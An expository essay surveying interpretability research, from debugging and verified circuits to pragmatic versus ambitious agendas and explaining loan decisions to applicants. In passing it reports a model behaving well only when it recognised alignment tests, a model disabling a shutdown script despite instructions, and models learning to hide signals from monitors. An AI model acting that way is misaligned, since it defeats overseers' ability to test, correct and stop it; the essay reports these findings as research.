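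Testing reveals less about a network than about an ordinary program. A programmer who changes a sorting routine can see which parts of the program call it, so she knows where to look for side effects, but a weight in a network may contribute to almost every output. Testing on a sample can also miss rare failures. If an engineer tests a repaired model on 512 random prompts and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At a million prompts a day, that would be nearly 6,000 failures. This might be acceptable for a tool that suggests email replies, but a low average rate gives little protection against someone searching for prompts that fail.

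Somani's later experiment bears on both arguments. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied two simple behaviours in a language model about the size of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first was choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the second was choosing a square or curly bracket to match an earlier one. He looked for a small circuit that gave the right answers on a development set of prompts, then tested it on new prompts.

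The bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts in the first round and, with more development prompts, on 255 of 256 in the second. In the third round it got all 512 new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text. Circuits for quotation marks made no errors in the first two rounds, but the third-round circuit missed one of 512 prompts. These results support Somani's distrust of samples, since a circuit can look exact until someone tests it on a few hundred more prompts.

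He therefore changed the model to make it easier to verify. He replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs and froze everything else except the connections that carry the programs' results into the model. The resulting circuit had three connections and used only one of the two programs. He verified it on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. He concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".

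The experiment did not involve a repair, because the model could already close quotations. It does show how hard localisation can be. Before Somani installed the programs, he switched off the same two attention heads and found that the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. It had another way to do the job. Had this been a harmful behaviour, an engineer who removed those two heads would have left it almost intact. (Switching off the whole circuit was more effective, and reduced the number of correct answers to 710.)

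A certificate for D does not cover inputs outside D. Somani's changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 24.67 to 25.57, which was within the limit of 28.62 he had set beforehand. He reports the rise, but he found it by measuring on sample text, not by proof. He also kept one input from outside D on which the solver had found a counterexample.

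A person can run the model on every prompt in a list of 1,280, and Somani acknowledges that this is enough to compare its decisions. A solver is more useful when D is too large to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Possible images can't all be listed either, because each pixel's brightness can vary continuously. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits in image models that provably stay close to the full model throughout a small region around each chosen image. Circuits they found by sampling could stop matching the model after tiny changes to the image.

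Where proof is available, it is a better check than testing, especially if someone may be looking for failures. But a system can be debuggable without it. An engineer who follows the ordinary steps without a proof has still debugged the model, though a proof would make her more certain of the result.

### Casper's engineering standard

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by how well they perform useful engineering tasks, compared with any other method that could do the same job. In an interview that year, he told Daniel Filan that he valued interpretability for "finding bugs and guiding the fixing of these bugs".

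In 2015, Google's photo software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. In one of the posts, Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix the error. Alice painstakingly traces the neurons and weights involved and publishes a detailed account of them. When a colleague edits the model based on her account, it starts to label many gorillas as people. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training photographs include very few black people. He suggests adding more and retraining the model, which mostly solves the problem.

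Casper made up the ending, so the parable isn't evidence that methods like Bob's usually win. It does show that Casper would give Bob full credit for the repair, even though Bob couldn't say how the model recognises anything. Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. This also removed the failure without explaining it, but photographs of real gorillas lost their label, so it would not meet Somani's requirement that the rest of the model's behaviour stay the same.

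In Casper's sense, a tool is useful if it helps people predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, guide changes to the model, or replace it with something simpler. A plausible explanation of what a neuron does isn't enough. For example, the idea that a neuron responds to dogs is a hypothesis, and it becomes interesting to an engineer when somebody removes the neuron and sees what the network can no longer do.

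He gave Filan several reasons for putting engineering first. Very capable systems might arrive soon, and people would need working tools by then. Most interpretability research within AI safety aimed at basic understanding, so he wanted to shift the balance. Practical tasks also give clearer signs of progress than exploration. He accepted that engineers benefit from basic research, often indirectly, but he thought people had been making similar promises for basic research since about 2017 without remarkable results.

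He applied the standard a year later in *EIS XIII*, a review of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. Before the work came out, he had estimated the probability that it would achieve each of several things. He then scored it on a scale where a paper that met his expectations would get about zero, and it got −0.74. He considered the work useful for science but wrote that it did not yet show that the method was "helpful and competitive for diagnostic and debugging tasks".

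Casper and Somani mostly worry about different inputs. Somani wants certainty about a set of inputs that the engineer has already described. Casper thinks interpretability could be most valuable for inputs nobody would think to include, such as a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. A proof about the described set gives no protection against a trigger outside it. Casper has tested interpretability tools by planting such triggers in image classifiers.

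Researchers can also find strange failures without describing a model's internals. Filan mentioned a program trained to beat the best Go-playing systems. It was a generally poor player that a beginner could learn to beat in a day or two, but it exploited a weakness in the stronger systems. Decent human players could watch its games and copy the strategy. Casper counts such attacks as a form of interpretation because they reveal something true and useful about the system, even if they reveal little about the mechanism.

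### Users who correct the model themselves

The person who makes the repair doesn't have to be an engineer. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes *explanatory debugging*, in which software shows a user the reasons for its predictions and the user corrects the model by editing those reasons. The paper's program, EluciDebug, looks like an email reader and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. It displays every word the model uses, with bars showing how strongly the word points to each sport. The user can add a word, remove one, or drag a bar up or down.

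The underlying model is simple enough for these edits to work directly. It estimates how likely each word is to appear in messages about each sport, mainly by counting. To avoid probabilities of zero, it adds a small pretend count for every word, normally 1, which the user can increase by dragging a bar upwards. Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 100 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" occurs once. Its estimated probability is (1 + 1) / (100 + 10), or 1.8%. If the user raises the pretend count for "goalie" from 1 to 9, the probability becomes (1 + 9) / (100 + 18), or 8.5%, and the word counts as much stronger evidence of hockey.

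After each edit, EluciDebug marks the messages whose predicted folder has changed, so the user can check for side effects right away, much as a programmer does by rerunning old tests. An undo button reverses any number of steps.

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The model began with ten labelled messages, and each person had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, where they could only put messages in the correct folder and let the model learn from them. The EluciDebug users ended with more accurate models, averaging 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the model.

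The EluciDebug study seems to support combining explanation with repair, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from understanding, because users could both see and edit the model's reasons. People who understood the model better tended to produce better models, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Most people in both groups also didn't understand that folder size affected the model's predictions, although EluciDebug displayed this.

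The version without explanations did better in one comparison. Its users labelled 182 messages on average, compared with 47 for the EluciDebug users. When Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt the models using every word in the labelled messages, the models from users who had only labelled scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for those from EluciDebug users. The rebuilt models ignored the EluciDebug users' edits to individual words, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of those edits. It does show that many labels can produce a better model without anyone seeing inside it, which is the kind of competition Casper wants.

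Email is an easy case in one respect, because the user decides what counts as correct. If she wants a colleague's messages about hockey in her sports folder, they belong there. No lender would let the refused loan applicant choose the penalty for missed payments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish the developer who updates a model from the person who judges its explanations. For a model that classifies medical records, the judge might be a doctor. For the loan model, it might be someone who knows the lender's policy and the law, and who could say whether the form should count before the engineer removes it.

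### Whether a debuggable model is one that people understand

Somani also claims that debuggability includes both legibility (explanations that people can follow) and scientific understanding. If he is right, researchers could get legibility and scientific understanding by pursuing debuggability.

Somani's three requirements don't guarantee this. Suppose a chatbot sometimes prints a customer's password, and an engineer adds a filter to its final step that blanks out the password. The filter's trigger is active exactly when the chatbot is about to print a password, the repaired chatbot never prints one, and nothing else changes. The engineer could prove all this for every prompt in D without knowing why the chatbot reveals passwords. Somani would probably object that the filter isn't the mechanism responsible, and he says that localisation should separate mechanisms that generalise from those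 that merely correlate with the behaviour. But the filter passes every check on D, so he would need a further standard to exclude it.

A certificate can also be impossible to follow. Somani's bracket circuit matched the model on all 512 new prompts only when it included every attention head, and a circuit that large explains very little. He writes in the paper that "Sparse explanation and exactness are different goals", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. Even in the original post, he treats presenting verified results to human operators as a separate problem.

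Understanding does help with proof, though. In *Compact Proofs*, a talk on interpretability, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) propose measuring the quality of understanding by compression. The loan model shows why this is appealing. An engineer could prove that the form no longer matters by running all 72 applications and comparing the results. She could also point out that the repaired equation doesn't include the form, so the form can't affect the score. The second proof takes one line and covers every possible application, including those outside D. Understanding the repaired part of the model therefore lets her prove more with less work, although she could certify the 72 decisions without it.

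Scientific understanding is harder to get through debugging, because an engineer is free to change the system she studies. Somani replaced part of his model with a readable program, and he is careful not to claim that the original attention heads worked like that program. The replacement may be an improvement for someone who needs a reliable way to close quotations, but it doesn't tell a scientist how the original model closed them.

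## Understanding the mechanism as the goal

Some researchers want to know how a network works even when nothing has gone wrong. They have to say what would count as an explanation and how to check it. They also disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. Since late 2025, two of the best-known teams in the field have announced that complete explanation is no longer their main aim.

### Whether networks lack explanations

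Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that neural networks are explainable, though people often say otherwise, because four familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to them as they would to anything else scientists study. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density.

| Account | What an explanation does | Applied to the mammogram network |
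|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from laws and facts | The label follows from the weights, the image and the rule that the most probable class wins |
| Inductive-statistical | Infers the event, or its probability, from statistical laws and facts | The training procedure and the 41,479 training images make accurate labels probable |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the processes and interactions that led to the event | Signals pass from layer to layer, and nodes combine them |
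| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the event | The parts are nodes and layers, and their activity is sending and receiving signals |

The refused loan fits the first row. Anyone can deduce the refusal from the equation, the woman's application and the rule that a score of zero or more earns a loan. A network with billions of weights requires a far longer deduction of the same kind. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that adding complexity never makes something less explainable.

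Complexity does make things harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues think the field treats "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, so people ask for an explanation when they already have one that they can't follow. In their view, understanding something requires having an explanation and meeting some further condition, such as grasping it. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. The new explanation may cover all or part of the old one, hold for every input or only some, and be exact or approximate. LIME's simple model, for example, is approximate and holds only near one input.

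This definition of explanation is very permissive, since a printout of every weight would qualify. Some philosophers reply that an explanation has to suit its audience, and that if it helps nobody understand, it is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their view lets in many bad explanations. The disagreement is partly about what the word "explanation" means, but their distinction clearly describes the aim of a scientist who studies networks. She already has a complete explanation that nobody can use, and she wants a shorter one. The shorter one may be false, so she needs a way to test it.

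### How researchers test a circuit

Most work on circuits relies on a causal idea of explanation close to the philosopher James Woodward's. On Woodward's account, as Erasmus and colleagues describe it, a successful explanation shows how the outcome depends on things that could have been different. A causal explanation of a network is therefore a claim about what would change if somebody intervened.

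Suppose the lender replaces its equation with a neural network, and a researcher finds an internal activation that is high whenever an applicant used form B. The activation might cause refusals, or it might be a by-product that no later part of the network uses. To find out, the researcher runs the refused woman's application again, sets that one activation to the value it usually has for form A, and lets the rest of the network compute as normal. If the refusal becomes an approval, the activation contributed to the refusal.

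A circuit claim covers many components at once, and the test has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs and a number that measures the behaviour.
2. Propose the components that make up the circuit.
3. Keep the circuit running normally, replace the activity of everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is *sufficient*.
4. Replace the activity of the circuit, keep everything else, and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the circuit is *necessary*.

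In *ablation*, researchers replace a component's activity with another value. They often use its average activity, so that the component still produces a typical value but no longer responds to the input.

A common measure of faithfulness puts the result on a scale from the ablated model to the full one:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the behaviour's measure in the whole model, m(C) is the measure when only circuit C runs normally, and m(∅) is the measure after ablating everything. Suppose the behaviour is closing a quotation with the right mark, and the measure is the right mark's average lead over the wrong one in the model's raw scores. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

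| What runs normally | Average lead | F |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the circuit | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Everything except the circuit | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The circuit is close to sufficient, since it recovers 80% of the behaviour by itself, but it is far from necessary, because the rest of the model recovers 60% without it. The model must have another way to close quotations, as Somani's did. Sometimes this other way appears only after the ablation, when later components change their activity to make up for the missing part. This effect, called *self-repair*, makes a component look less important than it is when the model runs normally.

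A high score can also be misleading. If the circuit gives a lead of 7.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, its average lead is 4.0 and F is 1, even though the circuit recovered nothing on the second prompt. The whole model always scores 1 too, so a faithfulness score means little unless the circuit is much smaller than the model.

The choice of replacement values also matters, as the original loan equation shows. The form B term averages −2 over the 72 applications from the earlier example. Replacing the woman's −4 with −2 raises her score from −1 to 1, so she gets the loan and the term looks important. But the average over form B applications alone is −4, so the replacement changes nothing and the term looks irrelevant. The same can happen when researchers average over prompts for a single task. Anything that stays constant across those prompts is unchanged by the ablation, so the proposed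 circuit can rely on it without including it.

*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test. The researcher specifies exactly what information each component carries, then replaces its activity with activity from another input that should carry the same information. If a component carries only the applicant's choice of form, replacing its activity with that from any other form B application should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the component was also carrying other information.

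### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants researchers to aim for full understanding. In his December 2025 post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he gives two main reasons.

Gao first draws an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a fault by adding lines that print a few values while the program runs, but each run gives her only a little information, and she may form a misleading picture from it. A debugger lets her inspect the running program, and she may notice at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanism would help in the same way, especially when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. For example, an honest model and a scheming model might give identical answers in every test.

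His second reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. A person who fixes software this way doesn't know what will bring the problem back. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of seeing when it is about to fail.

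Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress, and his main evidence is the size of circuits. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the model's other main type of layer. Gao's team trains new models in which most weights are zero, leaving far fewer connections to trace. In these models, the team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

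The team also used a somewhat harder test than the 2022 researchers did, replacing everything outside the circuit with average activity from all the training text rather than from prompts for the task. Gao concedes that this test is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. This makes him optimistic about measurement, because the field can improve a lot before it runs out of tests.

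Gao acknowledges a weakness in the comparison of sizes. His team built its models to be easy to explain, so their circuits don't show how an ordinary model does the same job. He guesses that the team could extend its techniques to existing models. He also thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers a lot about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2. This is still a research plan, and the circuits are evidence only for its first stage.

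One commenter on Gao's post objected that it used debugging to justify a different goal, and that "a vision for debugging would look quite different". If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter thought it unattainable, because large models contain more detail than a person can hold. Even with time to look things up, the person would still have to rule out some hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes her answer wrong. The commenter thought it more realistic to aim for good but imperfect evidence, although self-repair makes even that difficult. But with that aim, the commenter wrote, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them more likely to apply to future systems.

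The objection to the debugging analogy seems right. A programmer with a debugger can inspect any part of a program, but she usually understands only the part she is working on. The analogy therefore supports building tools that make any part of a network readable on demand, which is a more modest goal than explaining the whole network.

Gao's second reason better supports explanation as a goal in its own right. If the lender's engineer knows that the marketing campaign produced the form B pattern, she can predict that retraining on the same records will bring it back. An engineer who kept retraining until the woman got her loan can't predict that. But the useful knowledge here is about the data, and an engineer could have it without knowing anything about the weights.

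Another commenter gave a different reason to pursue ambitious research. If developers use an internal signal to correct a model, training may teach the model to hide that signal. Understanding the mechanism might be harder to evade, and it would let developers correct the problem "at the root". The commenter presented this as a hope, and it depends on the research succeeding in time.

### The case for partial understanding

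Neel Nanda and his colleagues made the opposing case in the same month, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year, the team had shifted from complete reverse-engineering towards problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference to obtain a *steering vector*, a direction associated with recognising a test. When the team subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

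Nanda and his colleagues emphasise how little the Anthropic team needed to understand. The team had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, and one pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years. They also note that subtracting a vector may have side effects, so researchers have to check that the new behaviour comes from suppressing the model's recognition of the test. The rise from 0% to 8% doesn't establish that by itself.

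The Google DeepMind team lists several reasons why complete reverse-engineering still seems far off:

- Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*.
- Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity with a significant error, and the error shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read.
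- Current models work through long exchanges and use other software, which makes the process much more complicated than a single prediction.
- Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable ones.

The team thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by choosing a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. It doesn't conclude that ambitious work is useless or should stop, but it wants the field to judge ambitious methods by their results on such tasks. In 2024 the team worked on lowering the error of sparse autoencoders, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't.

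A proxy task can still test understanding. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut the model down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence over the maths, the model complied every time.

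This explanation is causal in the sense that circuit researchers use, because it correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. But the researchers who tested it intervened on the prompt and identified no component of the network. The explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants the model to allow shutdown, but a scientist still doesn't know how the network weighed the two instructions.

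The most direct objection to this programme is that people can rarely predict which research will matter. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and having to consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. The DeepMind team partly agrees. Its members think some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, though they disagree about how much to do. But they expect researchers to do too much of it, because many find it the most appealing. They therefore recommend that researchers set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that their discovery helps with.

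Two weeks would be very short for research like Gao's, although the team allows longer for slow work such as designing new kinds of network. A short limit is useful when a researcher could tell quickly that an idea is failing, but less so for a theory that has no applications until most of it is in place.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the company most closely associated with explaining whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that this was no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had aimed to break a network into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce behaviour. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

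Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey also thinks safety work now needs interpretability more than it used to. Developers catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and its written reasoning, and this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes behaved badly in real incidents.

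*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating a model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of the model being studied, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in it.

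Training doesn't directly reward these descriptions for being readable or faithful, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that they become more informative as training continues. A description also covers only what an activation contains, not the mechanism. For the lender's network, it might read "applicant used form B". That would help an investigator, but she would still need to intervene on the network to find out whether it used the information to refuse anyone.

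*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of the pragmatic programme, makes the harsher complaint that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description, and that these tools may describe thoughts that the model never had. The post uses them as an example of a wider problem. Researchers say they will value both understanding and practical results, but practical results end up counting for more because a method has to beat methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. Researchers keep only the methods that pass this test, whether or not they increase anyone's understanding.

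The complaint is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model. Monitoring is easier, because developers can measure how often a monitor catches known problems and how often it raises false alarms. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

### A defence of theory

Christopher Potts of Stanford University defended theoretical work in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a few months before Gao and Nanda published their posts. He responds to people who think AI is an engineering field that can do without deep explanations. He compares them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics, or structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind. Any particular theory may be wrong, but he thinks good causal theories eventually lead to new techniques and products.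 He also expects networks to be easier to understand than living things, since people designed and built them and can examine every part.

His examples are improvements to models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for seeing which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, and used it to build one of the best classifiers of its time. More recently, researchers found the "ABABA" circuit described earlier and used what they learned to design better versions of a different kind of network. In both cases, people understood something first and found the application later, as defenders of curiosity-driven research would expect.

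Potts is much less positive about safety, where he wrote that he still had no success story to point to. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit.

If his reputation depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a lot of adversarial testing for now and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. His position is therefore closer to the pragmatic one than his defence of theory might suggest, and Nanda and his colleagues list him among their influences. He expects behavioural tests to fail eventually, as the stakes rise and the tests become more adversarial. The Sonnet 4.5 tests, which stopped working once the model recognised them, are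 an early example of such a failure.

### Whether networks are easier to read than researchers thought

The choice between complete and partial explanation depends partly on how tangled networks are. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks the field has badly overestimated this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition, which he helped produce while at OpenAI.

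According to the theory of superposition, a network that has too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If so, researchers can learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron, and they first have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. The best-known evidence came from a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

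He also reconsiders a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later use. A stored signal should have something that reads it, but Cammarata says that no later neuron reads this combination. He argues that the pattern was present in the network, but that he and Olah had inferred its causal role without finding anything that used it.

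The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, people can easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things.

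His figures for language models are more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had estimated that about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model were interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's function expands in steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

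Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns readers not to rely too heavily on the percentages, which depend on how weak a response has to be before he ignores it and on what he counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which he could count as one subject or several. This flexibility is a problem for his argument, because a generous observer can find a connection between many pairs of things after seeing them together.

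Other researchers were divided. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Potts calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim.

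Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because the two figures measure different things. Someone could recognise what nearly every neuron responds to and still know very little about how billions of connections turn those responses into an answer. If Cammarata is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than the DeepMind team believes, and researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to get started. Self-repair and long exchanges would still be just as difficult.

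A label such as "Titanic neuron" describes when a neuron is active. It becomes part of a causal explanation once researchers can use it to predict what silencing the neuron will change. Cammarata wants to test explanations by having AI agents run experiments on a very large scale.

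## Justifying decisions to the people they affect as the goal

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know whether the lender had good grounds and, if not, how to challenge the refusal. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims primarily to help people judge whether a decision was justified, and only secondarily to help control and improve the system. When Bhatt and colleagues interviewed companies, they found that engineers were the main users of explanations, which suggests that the companies had the opposite priorities.

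### Causes and justifications

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is unjustified. A lender that writes "you lost four points for using form B" has explained the refusal accurately and given the applicant her best argument against it. Zerilli's example is a network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. LIME showed that it relied on whether there was snow in the background. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so anyone can reject it as a reason for the classification without learning anything else about the network.

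It is easy to reject because everybody knows what a wolf is. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people usually rely on intuition like this to judge a model from a description of it, and that they often have no such intuition to rely on. They distinguish *inscrutable* models, whose rules people can't follow even when they can inspect them, from *nonintuitive* models, whose rules people can follow without seeing why those rules should hold.

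Selbst and Barocas give the example of a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors could recognize the error because they knew that patients with asthma got to hospital sooner and received more urgent treatment. Selbst and Barocas then ask what a doctor should make of a model that relies on skin cancer instead. The pattern might be an accident of the data or a real discovery, and medical intuition can't settle which. They also cite a finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. An employer could explain a hiring model based on this rule in one sentence, but a rejected candidate still wouldn't know whether the rejection was fair.

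The penalty for form B is a similar case, since nobody could judge it without knowing about the marketing campaign.

### How much explanation a justification needs

Zerilli thinks people can often judge a decision without a full account of the mechanism behind it, because they already judge each other's decisions that way. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded most council members, not to see scans of the members' brains.

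Zerilli sets two conditions for such an explanation. It must be brief enough to understand, and it must let people predict, well above chance, what the system will do with other inputs. The second condition is a check that the stated reasons were the real ones. Zerilli borrows the approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that the easiest way to predict a chess program is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. The predictions can be good even if nothing inside the program resembles a wish. Zerilli likewise accepts a simplified account of a network as long as it predicts what the network does.

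The loan model exposes a weakness in these conditions. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that people with a clean payment record need an income of 45,000. The rule is brief, and it correctly predicts the decision for every application with a clean record made through form B. The applicant could check it against everyone she knows who used that form and never find an exception. It fails only for people with clean records who used form A, because they need 25,000. Prediction is a good test of an explanation only if someone chooses test cases with the possible fault in mind.

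Zerilli doesn't claim that an explanation that meets his conditions makes a decision right. To judge that, people also need to know the standards of the field, such as what counts as prudent lending. He also accepts that some cases call for a deeper account, such as a correlation that nobody can make sense of, or a malfunction that engineers may have to understand in detail before fixing it. His argument therefore supports treating justification and debugging as separate goals, since an explanation that lets people judge a decision may not be enough to repair the system.

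### Whether testing can replace explanation

People also trust things with a good record, even when nobody can fully explain them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports a 2022 discussion between Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University and Boris Babic of the University of Toronto. They agreed that people overvalue explanations of how a model works. Babic pointed out that patients take prescription drugs without knowing how the drugs work, because they trust the process regulators use to check them.

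Both speakers also saw problems with explanations of models that nobody can read directly. Doshi-Velez compared such an explanation to a snapshot of a small piece of ground, which may look flat even if it is part of a mountain. Babic imagined a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who says it was because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. He thought post hoc methods produce reasons like this, fitted to the decision afterwards.

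The philosopher Alex John London argues that people should judge algorithms by how well they work. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, while some treatments based on convincing theories harmed patients. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) replies that a doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribed it. A model that makes or supports decisions has taken over part of the doctor's job, so people can reasonably expect reasons from it.

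A good record doesn't settle the applicant's case either. The form B term improved predictions on the lender's past loans, so a test of accuracy on similar loans would count in its favour, though a test that switches the form on each application would count against it. Testing can justify the decisions of a system that nobody can trace, but only if the tests cover what people could reasonably object to, and somebody has to decide what that includes.

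Buijsman also discusses Scott Robbins, who argues that a requirement to explain would make machine learning pointless. To use an explanation, Robbins says, somebody must know which considerations are acceptable, and programmers could then write those considerations into an ordinary program. Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons they couldn't have written down as rules. Most of us can recognise bad driving, for example, without being able to specify good driving. The loan falls between these two cases, because the lender could easily list what may count, such as income and missed payments, but needs past data to work out how much each should count.

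### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may not need to know anything about the model's internals to act on a refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they think these counterfactuals can serve all three purposes.

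Let f be the model, x the application and y′ the decision the applicant wanted. A counterfactual is another application, x′, for which f(x′) = y′. The ideal one is the nearest, which means the one with the smallest distance d(x, x′). Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

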